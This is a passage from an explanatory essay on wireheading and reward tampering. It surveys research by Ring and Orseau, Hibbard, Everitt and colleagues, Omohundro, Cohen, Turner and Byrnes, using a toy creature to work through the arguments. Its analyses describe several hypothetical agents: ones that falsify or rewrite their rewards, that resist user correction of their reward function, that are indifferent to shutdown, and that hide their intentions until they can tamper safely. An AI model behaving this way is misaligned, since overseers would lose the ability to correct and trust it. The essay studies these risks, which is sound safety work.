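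The other agents face harder choices. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. If pursuing the real goal is dangerous, it may prefer the box anyway. The prediction-seeker has to blind itself to avoid mistakes, but then it cannot see danger coming. The knowledge-seeker also needs to survive, but even if it stays intact, it learns nothing in a world without surprises.

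How much of this carries over to animals is uncertain. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and they establish the survival equivalence only for the special case with the simpleton. They say the equivalence has a more general meaning for real reward-seeking agents with access to a delusion box, but that is a judgment about plausibility. The agent's code is stored in the world but runs outside it on an infinitely fast "oracle", so nothing in the world can slow the agent's thinking, whereas starvation can impair an animal's. A year later, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) dropped the oracle and let the environment carry out all the agent's computations, which is closer to an organism's situation.

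### The creature that must eat

The need to eat interrupts the example creature's self-stimulation without removing the reason for it. As before, eating yields a signal of 0.6 per step, self-stimulation yields 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose that the creature now dies after five steps in a row without food, though it receives the signal for the fifth. Stimulating itself until it dies returns only about 4.10, against 6 for always eating, but four steps of stimulation followed by one meal, repeated, return

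$$\frac{1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.9^5} \approx 9.36.$$

The creature differs slightly from Ring and Orseau's survival agent because it cannot eat and stimulate itself in the same step, so it gets 0.4 less reward whenever it eats. If it could do both at once, it would get a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it lived, and it would only have to stay alive.

Unreliable food makes the creature more careful. Suppose one in ten attempts to eat fails. Waiting until the fifth step then carries a 10% risk of death in each cycle, and the return falls to about 8.1. If the creature starts looking for food on the fourth step, it has time for a second attempt and the return is about 8.8, though it still spends most of its time stimulating itself.

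All these plans require the creature to know how long it has gone without food. If stimulation also suppressed its hunger, the creature might not eat in time to survive. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker avoids this problem because it keeps its information about the true reward, but an organism may not be able to alter one internal signal without disturbing the others.

### Defining utility on a model of the world

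Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, accepts that Ring and Orseau's agents would use the box, but blames the way the agents' utility is defined. He doesn't think knowledge-seekers are a general solution, since people will want to build agents for purposes other than learning. He proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations.

He starts with the example of his own dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs themselves, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about how they are. He also receives false observations when he watches a film on television, but he knows the film is make-believe and doesn't use it to update his beliefs about the real world.

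Formally, the agent first finds the single program that best explains its history, and then uses that program to estimate what is going on in the world:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, including states the agent cannot observe. The agent averages the utility of these histories, weighting each by its probability under the model.

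In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent watches a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random one. At each step the agent guesses the switch's next position, and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. As long as it keeps watching, it can be certain on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. It can also overwrite its own view of the switch. If it did so permanently, it would lose track of the real switch and its average would fall to 0.5, so it leaves its view alone. An agent that got utility when its guess matched what it *saw* would overwrite its view, because it could make itself see whatever it had guessed and average 1.

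The model-based agent keeps its observations accurate here because it needs the information they provide. Hibbard points out that if the world were fully deterministic, an agent that had learned an accurate model could predict everything without observing it. The agent would then have no further reason to keep its observations accurate, but it would also gain nothing from deceiving itself. He also stresses that utility must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, because otherwise the agent could not foresee that overwriting its observations would deprive it of information.

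The same change would end the example creature's habit. If the creature valued only the digestion of food in its model of the world, always eating would still be worth 6, but the value of eating once every five steps would fall from 9.36 to about 0.96.

It is difficult to specify what the agent should value, because the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designer can only describe what to look for, such as a particular person and that person's health, and the agent must then match the description to something in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. Hibbard concludes that his method cannot work in a world about which the designer knows nothing, but he expects it to work for agents that people build for the physical world. He suspects, based on introspection, that humans do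 something similar when they learn a model of the world and attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers. He demonstrates the method with two small examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

The model also has to be accurate. In his later note on wireheading, Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and worse problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

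An agent whose utility depends on the state of the world can still have an incentive to delude itself. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) divide the state into a part that describes any delusion and a part that describes everything else. They prove that an agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility depends only on the second part. But "the reward I receive after any falsification" also describes the state of the world, and an agent that valued this would falsify its reward. An organism could have the same problem, because its reward circuit is part of the world that its model can represent. An organism that valued activity in that circuit would stimulate the circuit even if its model were perfectly accurate.

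Letting the agent learn its utility function from reward avoids having to write the function by hand, but it can bring the delusion back. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that can reach either a neutral position or a loss. The agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that its principal, the person it works for, values a loss at −1, and a 1/3 chance that they value it at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 in either case. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to 1, it will take this reward as conclusive evidence that the principal wanted a loss. It therefore values this plan at 1 and chooses it over the neutral position.

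Everitt and Hutter propose allowing an action only if the agent expects to see each reward afterwards with exactly the probability implied by its current beliefs about the principal's values. Faking a reward of 1 after a loss breaks this rule, since the agent would be certain to see a reward that its beliefs make only 1/3 likely. Without the fake reward, losing is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter tested the rule in a toy world with 20 states. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with a falsified reward, while under most settings the agent bound by the rule could choose only states with unfalsified rewards. However, applying the rule required two states that the designers already knew to be free of delusion, and the theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

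## When would an agent rewrite its reward function, and when would it protect it?

The agents with a delusion box falsified their observations but kept their rule for scoring them. An agent that could also change the rule could raise its score without falsifying anything. Whether it would want to depends on whether it judges the change by its current rule or by the one it would have afterwards. Similarly, a child may be dismayed at the thought of growing up to have no interest in climbing trees, although the adult will not miss it.

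### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled this choice by giving every action two parts:

$$a_t = (\check a_t,\; u_{t+1}).$$

The part $\check a_t$ affects the world, as an ordinary action does, and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The utility function serves as a reward function and gives scores between 0 and 1. An agent that wants to keep its current utility function picks $u_{t+1} = u_t$. If it picks a different one, its behaviour changes too, because at each step it takes the best action according to its current function. The model lets the agent make any change at any time, which exaggerates what real agents can do. But if an agent with unlimited access to its utility function would not change it, limiting that access gives the agent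 no new reason to do so.

Let $h'$ be the history after the agent has acted and received its next observation, and let $\pi$ be its policy. The paper defines three kinds of agent by how they value an action:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\bigr]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t}(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi}(h')\bigr]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t}(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\bigr]$$

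A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the reward function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the whole future with its current reward function, but it predicts that future as if its current policy would keep choosing its actions, so it overlooks how a rewrite would change its later choices. A realistic agent also uses its current reward function, but it correctly predicts that the policy it is about to adopt, $\pi_{t+1}$, will choose its next actions.

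The example creature can illustrate the difference. It gets 0.6 for each step of digestion, discounts by 0.9 and dies after five steps without food. Leave self-stimulation aside for now, and suppose that the creature can replace its reward function with one that gives 1 at every step of its life. After that it has no reason to eat except to stay alive, so suppose it eats every fifth step. It would value its two options as follows:

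| Kind of creature | Keep the function and always eat | Rewrite the function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.96 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, the policy of always choosing the reward function that gives 1 to everything is at least as good as any other policy, because it earns the maximum value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. After the change, the agent may do anything in the world. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving reward, and people might find it hard to stop. It could also be indifferent to being shut down.

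An ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in a single rewrite. It therefore has no motive to rewrite its reward function or to avoid rewriting it. It may damage itself by accident, like a robot that runs into a rock and breaks its own computer.

According to the theorem about realistic agents, if such an agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the *original* utility function. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent adopted a policy that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, however small, so adopting that policy would have a lower expected value than keeping the old one, and an optimal agent would not have adopted it. The guarantee covers only situations that actually arise, so a later policy might be disastrous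 in circumstances the agent will never reach.

Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. According to the 2016 paper, even ignorant agents have such a policy available, but they may not follow it. The newer theorem shows that however a realistic agent breaks ties between equally good options, it makes only harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

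The paper's main example is an agent that plays chess. It submits moves as text and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The designer wants it to look for good moves, but the agent discovers a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility function to 1 in all circumstances. A hedonistic agent submits the command and then only needs to make sure that nobody reverses it. A realistic agent foresees that afterwards it would have no reason to choose one chess move over another and would win fewer games, so it doesn't submit the command.

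### Judging the future by the present function

The idea of having an agent evaluate possible futures by its present function, or current-function evaluation, is older than these theorems. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment, and its utility function $u$. It carries out a rewrite only after it has proved that

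$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the code as it is}).$$

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite that the machine might find if it kept searching, so the machine doesn't accept the first small improvement it finds. Both sides use the current utility function. Schmidhuber says the machine could not switch to a "bogus" utility function that promised large rewards, because it can replace its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to the current one.

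His examples include a machine that wants to avoid hunger. Its fridge is empty and the shops close in half an hour. It doesn't have time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that a small change of plan is better than staying at home. Requiring proof is a limitation, because the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. No animal works this way, but an animal could still judge a change to itself by what it wants now.

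*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) predicts that almost all intelligent systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their ways of measuring utility from corruption. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates the danger of modification with an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it would work against everything it used to want. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

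The 2016 theorems show that this argument for goal preservation assumes an agent foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its present function. Ignorant agents do not foresee the effect, and hedonistic agents do not judge their later behaviour by their present function.

Omohundro also recognises exceptions, in which an agent would change its own utility function. A function might refer to itself, as in "the total time for which the function stored inside me has the value zero", and the agent would best satisfy it by changing it. An agent might delete parts of a very large function to save storage. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might also add a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and reveal this to its rivals to deter attacks. His 2013 article adds cases in which refusing to change would be worse. A defeated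 military system that would otherwise be destroyed may accept new goals that keep some of its old ones, because a successor that pursues some of its aims is better, by its present function, than no successor.

*AI prediction case study 5* objects that the thesis seems to fit humans badly, because people do not maximise expected utility and seldom try to become more rational. This counts against the claim that any intelligent system will have these drives, but not against the theorems, which describe only agents that meet the conditions. Some people do seem to reason like a realistic agent, at least sometimes. Hibbard says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he expects that addiction would change his motives, and he would no longer value his health or his wife. He judges this future by his current motives and finds it bad.

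Judging plans by its current utility function can also prevent an agent from learning what it should want. *Value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich, but whose current utility function gives it no reason to fly to one place over another. One plan would give it a more informative function, and it would then deliver the sandwich properly, but the plan has no benefit under its current function. The post concludes that this drone should judge plans by the function it will have after acting. It argues that this does not allow traditional wireheading, because the updates are an abstract process and not a physical one. An organism cannot rely on that defence, because any change in what it values is a physical change in its body.

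### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues returned to the problem in the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering, this time with a reward function that other people can change as well as the agent. Their example is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. Two parameters, each either −1 or +1, determine the reward at every step:

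$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Someone has set the parameters the wrong way round, so the agent initially gets reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. If the agent steps on the tile where the user stands, the user corrects both. There is also a tile for each parameter, and the agent can flip that parameter's sign by standing on it. The rewards per step for some simple arrangements are as follows:

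| In the goal area | Initial function | After the user's correction | Both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward it will receive, whatever function produces it. In this grid, the best such agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. In Claim 1, Everitt and colleagues state the general result that a standard agent *may* have an incentive to tamper with its reward function. They write "may" because they derive their claims from diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. An incentive requires a path from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward, but such a path does not guarantee an incentive. For instance, an agent whose reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state would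 gain nothing by tampering with it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a stronger argument about standard agents. It compares one to a grizzly bear that does tricks for fish until it works out where the fish come from and no longer has any reason to do the tricks. An agent that expected to tamper later would also have reason to preserve itself and hide its intentions until it was powerful enough to tamper safely, so its good behaviour now would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. This argument assumes an agent that plans far ahead and aims at the reward itself, whereas Claim 1 assumes only that tampering can raise the reward.

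An agent that uses current-function evaluation adds up different rewards. At step $k$, it scores every later state with the parameters in force at step $k$:

$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-function: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k).$$

The agent no longer has an incentive to set both parameters to +1, because the higher rewards never enter the sum. But it may now spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, receive the user's correction, and then push them all out again to make room for diamonds. Economists and computer scientists call this time inconsistency. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that consider it when they plan from agents that ignore it.

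An agent that considers time inconsistency foresees that its later self will act on whatever reward function it has at that time. In the grid, it avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. It doesn't tamper with its reward function to get a higher reward, but it does protect that function even though it is wrong. According to Claim 2, under three assumptions, the only incentive such an agent may have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. This is Omohundro's goal preservation, and the agent is the same as the "realistic agent" of 2016.

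An agent that ignores time inconsistency plans as if its current reward function will never change. The user stands in its path and it has no reason to walk around them, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. According to Claim 3, it has no incentive to influence its reward function, under two of the same three assumptions. It also wouldn't take a detour to be corrected, so it would have gathered rocks if the user had been standing in a far corner.

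The ignoring agent plans much like the ignorant agent of 2016. Because it is indifferent to changes in its reward function, it will let people correct the function, so what looked like a fault in 2016 is now useful. But it is just as indifferent to accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the choice between the two designs open, since it depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than letting the user make changes. The learning algorithm may also determine how the agent behaves without anyone choosing a design. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, naturally consider time inconsistency, while Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at every later step, may naturally ignore it.

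They also describe agents that treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed, unknown reward function. Such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what it should collect. It gains nothing by falsifying the evidence, but it may want more evidence than the user wishes to give, and in the extreme could interrogate the user by force. Its designers must also specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to the intended function, and if they get this wrong, the agent may disregard a genuine correction.

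### Three assumptions, and a body that breaks them

Claim 2 assumes that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based. *Private* means that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. *Uninformative* means that knowing the function doesn't help the agent predict what will happen next in the world. *State-based* means that the reward the function gives to a future state depends only on that state, not on which reward function the agent will have by then. Claim 3 needs only the private and state-based conditions.

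Omohundro's exceptions each break one of these conditions. A utility function that refers to its own stored value is not state-based. A function that takes up valuable storage is not private, and neither is one that frightens rivals who can read it. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate. They also explain that the uninformative condition could fail if the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, since an agent might then change its function just to see the reaction.

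They don't test the assumptions on a living body, so we can only infer how an organism would fare. Privacy, already doubtful for living tissue, looks like the hardest condition to meet. Dopamine, the brain chemical most closely associated with reward signals, also affects movement, and people with Parkinson's disease have trouble moving because they have lost cells that produce it. Changing the chemistry of reward is therefore likely to change how active or alert an animal is, whatever it does next.

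A variant of the example creature shows how this could matter. Suppose only half its attempts to eat succeed. Ignoring starvation, trying to eat at every step is then worth 3 instead of 6. The critic's rule depends on the level of a hormone that also governs alertness. With more of the hormone, 90% of attempts would succeed, and trying at every step would be worth 5.4. But the critic would then also reward dozing, so the creature would try to eat on only 30% of steps. By its present reward function, that future is worth $0.3 \times 5.4 = 1.62$.

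A creature that considers time inconsistency foresees the dozing and leaves the hormone alone. But it would accept the change if it would still try to eat on more than about 56% of steps afterward, because the extra success would then outweigh the lost effort. A creature that ignores time inconsistency expects to keep eating as before, so it values the change at 5.4, releases the hormone and ends up with 1.62. In both cases, the creature is attracted by alertness, not by the rewards the new rule would bring. The creature that ignores time inconsistency no longer has the protection described in Claim 3, and it changes its critic for a side effect and ends up worse off.

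The uninformative condition also looks doubtful. When an animal stops liking a familiar food, this may be an early sign of illness, and a sudden appetite for salt may mean that its body is short of salt. A learner that notices these shifts can use them to predict what its body will do next. It then has a reason to let its critic keep changing with the body, and perhaps even to taste things just to see whether it likes them. Everitt and colleagues note that an ignoring agent can avoid this complication by assuming that its later selves will not observe their reward functions, but that would be a strange assumption for an animal that relies on hunger to tell it when to look for food.

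The state-based condition can hold even when the critic's output depends on hunger, because a fixed rule can take the state of the body as an input. It fails when part of the rule is itself a bodily state. In the earlier example, an organism with an energy store of 6 could lower its set point from 10 to 6. If its present function is "stay close to 10", the drive remains 16 and the change earns no reward. If the function is "stay close to whatever set point the body holds", the drive falls to 0 and the change earns a reward of 16. In the second case, the organism has an incentive to tamper even though it judges the future entirely by its present function.

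Claim 1 still holds despite these difficulties because it needs none of the three assumptions. A standard learner still has a reason to change its critic if its body lets it raise its reward signal that way. Current-function evaluation also still has its main effect where the reward function is state-based, because an organism that scores the future with its present rule gains nothing from a new rule's higher scores. However, the proof that the organism has no *other* reason to interfere does not carry over. Similarly, for Claim 2, an organism that foresees that its aims would change still has a reason to protect its critic, but other reasons may outweigh it, as alertness can for the creature.

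Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and how, and they name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. A fox does not know that a mushroom will alter its critic, so this effect cannot influence its decision to eat the mushroom, however it evaluates the futures it can imagine. The proofs have the same limits for machines. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, describes formal results on self-modification as conditional on assumptions about utility preservation, bounded rationality and how a system reasons about its successors.

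### What the creature's function refers to

Now give the original creature back its power to stimulate itself, with food that never fails. What each plan is worth depends on whether the creature's function rewards digestion or the signal that reaches the learner:

| Plan | Function rewards digestion | Function rewards the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Always eat | 6 | 6 |
| Four steps of stimulation, then a meal, repeated | 0.96 | 9.36 |
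| Stimulation until death | 0 | 4.10 |

In both columns the creature uses its present function throughout and foresees the consequences correctly. Current-function evaluation stops it from gaining by changing the function, but does not determine what the function measures. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its utility function is to make the register as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and increase the number directly. It has no reason to do that if its utility function depends on the games themselves.

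The theorem about realistic agents has the same gap. In the chess example, the agent's original utility function is the reward that arrives with each observation. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out a realistic agent altering the chess program to send a high reward after every move. That would be input tampering, which they treat as a separate problem.

A Gödel machine, too, could refuse every bogus utility function and still stimulate itself, because the utility function Schmidhuber gives as typical is the expected sum of future reward inputs. He briefly mentions this possibility. In environments he calls uninteresting, the machine gets the most reward by repeating a single action as quickly as possible to activate a "pleasure center", and it may then delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs.

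Goal preservation would lead either kind of creature to refuse a change to what it values, provided it foresees how it would behave afterwards. A creature that values digestion would refuse to become one that values the signal, because the change would cut the value of its future, judged by its present function, from 6 to 0.96. A creature that already values the signal would refuse the opposite change and so protect its habit of stimulating itself, because after the change it would always eat, and the signal it now wants would be worth 6 instead of 9.36.

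## Does an organism come to want the reward signal or the things that cause it?

A creature that values digestion and one that values its reward signal behave alike until they can get the signal without eating. The formal models give an agent one of these aims at the start. An animal has to learn its aims, and an ordinary meal provides both food and the signal, so eating alone does not determine which it will come to want.

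### Two explanations of the same rewards

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) presents the best-known argument that a capable learner will pursue the signal. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and an agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn for itself what its reward depends on.

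Two explanations fit everything it has seen so far. On the "distal" explanation, reward equals the number on the box. On the "proximal" one, reward equals the number the camera sees. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, these numbers have always been the same. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{proximal} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{distal} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{proximal})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{distal})} \times \frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})},$$

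and the first ratio on the right is 1. However much ordinary experience the agent collects, the odds stay where they started. Cohen and colleagues call this a fundamental ambiguity in the agent's data about its goal.

The agent can test which explanation is right by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will follow the number on the paper, which refutes the distal explanation. The agent then gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees for as long as it can.

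Whether the test is worth making depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the example creature has never stimulated itself, and gives a probability $p$ to the idea that doing so would produce a signal of 1. Otherwise it would produce nothing. As before, eating yields 0.6 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, but we can ignore starvation. If the trial works, the creature stimulates itself from then on and its return is 10. If it fails, the creature has missed one meal and its return is $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$. Never trying returns 6, so the trial pays when

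$$10p + 5.4(1-p) > 6, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.13.$$

The threshold for $p$ falls to about 0.015 with a discount factor of 0.99, but it is 0.6 for a creature that cares only about the next reward. Short-sightedness ("myopia") is one of the remedies Cohen and colleagues discuss.

Cohen goes through five assumptions in the interview. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, adds a sixth, about beating a weaker opponent. The table's right-hand column shows how they apply to a body.

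| Assumption | Box and camera | Organism |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of reward at least as well as a human | It thinks of both the box and the camera | A person can think of their own reward circuit, but a fox probably cannot |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It runs a test when the answer is worth the cost | Animals explore, but much of what they do is habit |
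| It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the distal explanation | An agent that already understands cameras can easily consider the proximal one | "Berries are good" is much simpler than any idea about neurons |
| Experiments are cheap | It needs a sheet of paper | A drug may be cheap, but an electrode requires a surgeon |
| The agent can secure control of its reward | It can keep control of what the camera sees | This depends on how much of the critic its decisions can affect |
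| An advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | People who try to stop it fail | Nobody guards a fox's critic |

Cohen thinks the assumption about bias fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates chess and rewards me when it registers a win", and a program that can only move pieces would struggle to test the longer idea. A fox is in much the same position when it comes to working out that its brain produces its reward, though someone who has read about dopamine is not.

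An organism also runs some of these experiments without meaning to. In the earlier toy case, the same food gave a signal of 0.3 to a moderately hungry creature and 0.5 to a very hungry one, so the creature can learn from ordinary meals that its reward doesn't depend on food alone. A cold that dulls the taste of dinner is rather like paper in front of the camera. But these experiences first suggest explanations involving the tongue and the stomach, and they don't single out the reward circuit, which is only the last in a series of proximal explanations.

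One part of Cohen and colleagues' argument does not apply to animals. In their account, people send an agent a reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent may conclude that the sending itself was what satisfied them. "No observation can refute that," they write. An animal's critic doesn't send rewards on anyone's behalf, so the animal can't misread what someone meant by them. It can only be uncertain about the narrower question of which event in the chain its reward depends on.

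A host of the podcast suggested showing the agent the paper trick during training and signalling that those rewards did not count. Cohen, supposing that a person would give this signal by pressing a button, replied that the agent could believe that reward is what the camera sees *unless the button is pressed*. This explanation is slightly more complicated than the proximal one and fits just as well. Cohen is open to the idea that many such complications might eventually make an agent ignore the proximal explanation. In a body, the equivalent would be a critic that caused nausea after false rewards, and the organism could still aim for "the signal, as long as I don't feel sick afterwards".

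The other host asked why the agent would stop at the camera when it could alter its own code. Cohen answered that setting a memory cell to its maximum would achieve little if people shut the agent down the next day, and that an agent already sure of its reward would not risk damaging its ability to act. The first host compared this to a person operating on their own brain. The other host found the comparison weak, because changing a line of code seems much easier than taking over the world. This disagreement is central for an organism, because its critic is nearby but surrounded by tissue that keeps the organism alive.

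### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that learning from reward does not usually produce an agent that pursues reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose to get the reward without doing the task rather than do the task unrewarded. Such an agent would rather receive the reward that normally comes from eating pizza than eat pizza that produced no reward.

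When someone bites into a pizza, the taste triggers reward in the brain. A process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or taking out a wallet after ordering. None of these is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and with repetition they might come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to expect it by default.

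He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which has no pleasant associations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and the robot later works out what the button does. If the robot pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made that outcome attractive. A robot that cares about trash would also foresee that pressing the button would lead it to stop collecting trash, and would leave the button alone for the same reasons that a realistic agent protects its reward function.

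One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected animals for reproductive fitness without making them want fitness.

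Certain learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner considers one that keeps a table of values for every state and repeatedly passes each value back to the states that lead there. If a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, its value would spread back through the table until the agent set off to find it. But this requires the algorithm to cover states that a real learner would never visit. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon die, so practical learners explore selectively and may never try the action that gives them control of their reward. Turner advises keeping a reward button away from a machine until it can predict what pressing the button would do.

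Turner agrees that AIXI, the model behind Ring and Orseau's agents, would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that any real system trained by reinforcement becomes more like AIXI as it improves. Cohen's assumptions concern how well an agent reasons and what it can do, and he takes a reinforcement learner to be, by definition, an agent that chooses actions to maximise reward. Turner disputes that training produces such an agent. Cohen replies, in effect, that fixed habits suffice only for narrow tasks, and that even a policy found by random mutation would have to reason about what it should accomplish to do well in unfamiliar situations. This is a good argument that a capable agent will investigate where its reward comes from, but an agent can understand the source of its reward without caring about it.

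Turner also narrowed his argument in 2023, adding a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and do not plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a discussion from 2024, cites the writer gwern for the opposing view that reward is the target of a broad range of algorithms. The clearest examples are planners, which are built to search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. People also plan, at least when a decision is important.

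By late 2025 Turner considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, although he still did not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. He had assumed that a learner would acquire its main aims before it had any idea of reward, as children come to love their friends before they hear of dopamine. But a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement training begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that the training can strengthen. He also distinguished wanting the signal from finding an unintended way to earn it (the gaming described earlier), and said that reports of gaming did not refute him.

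In a footnote to his essay, Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the same as reward, a reward optimizer would make that choice too. Turner doubts that they are the same, and thinks that people care about pleasure but also about other things.

### How a learned brain could come to want reward

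Steven Byrnes gives a more detailed account of the brain, in which wanting reward is one possible result of learning. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes human intelligence as the product of learning within a lifetime, using learning algorithms and a reward function that evolution supplied. In his *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he says the reward function is centred in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures beneath the cortex that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. He believes every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from these structures.

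The learned part of the brain forms thoughts and plans, and value predictors, trained on past reward, score them. These predictors respond to concepts in the person's model of the world. A person can therefore want reward only if they have a concept of reward, or of feeling good, and credit assignment has attached value to that concept.

Credit assignment tends to favour whichever concept came first. In the usual learning rule, a concept's value $V$ changes in proportion to an error,

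$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - \hat r),$$

where $r$ is the signal that arrives, $\hat r$ is the signal the organism predicted from everything it had in mind, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Once the example creature has learned that food brings 0.6, a meal produces an error of $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. If it only then forms the concept "my reward signal is high", ordinary meals will give that concept no value, because food already accounts for all the reward. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

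Byrnes thinks almost everyone has a weak drive to feel good, which matters when other things are equal, but almost no one has one that overrides everything else. He gives the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would cause intense feelings, yet the thought of taking it hardly appeals to him, because his value predictors learn from experience and hardly at all from what he reads. This mismatch between what he knows and what he finds attractive does not correct itself. If the predictors did come to match the reward function perfectly, Byrnes thinks the result would be wireheading.

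*Self-dialogue: Do Behaviorist Rewards Make Scheming AGIs?* leaves the question open for machines built like brains. It presents a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, in which the pessimist expects such a machine to want reward itself, or to want to force people to provide it.

### Three kinds of creature

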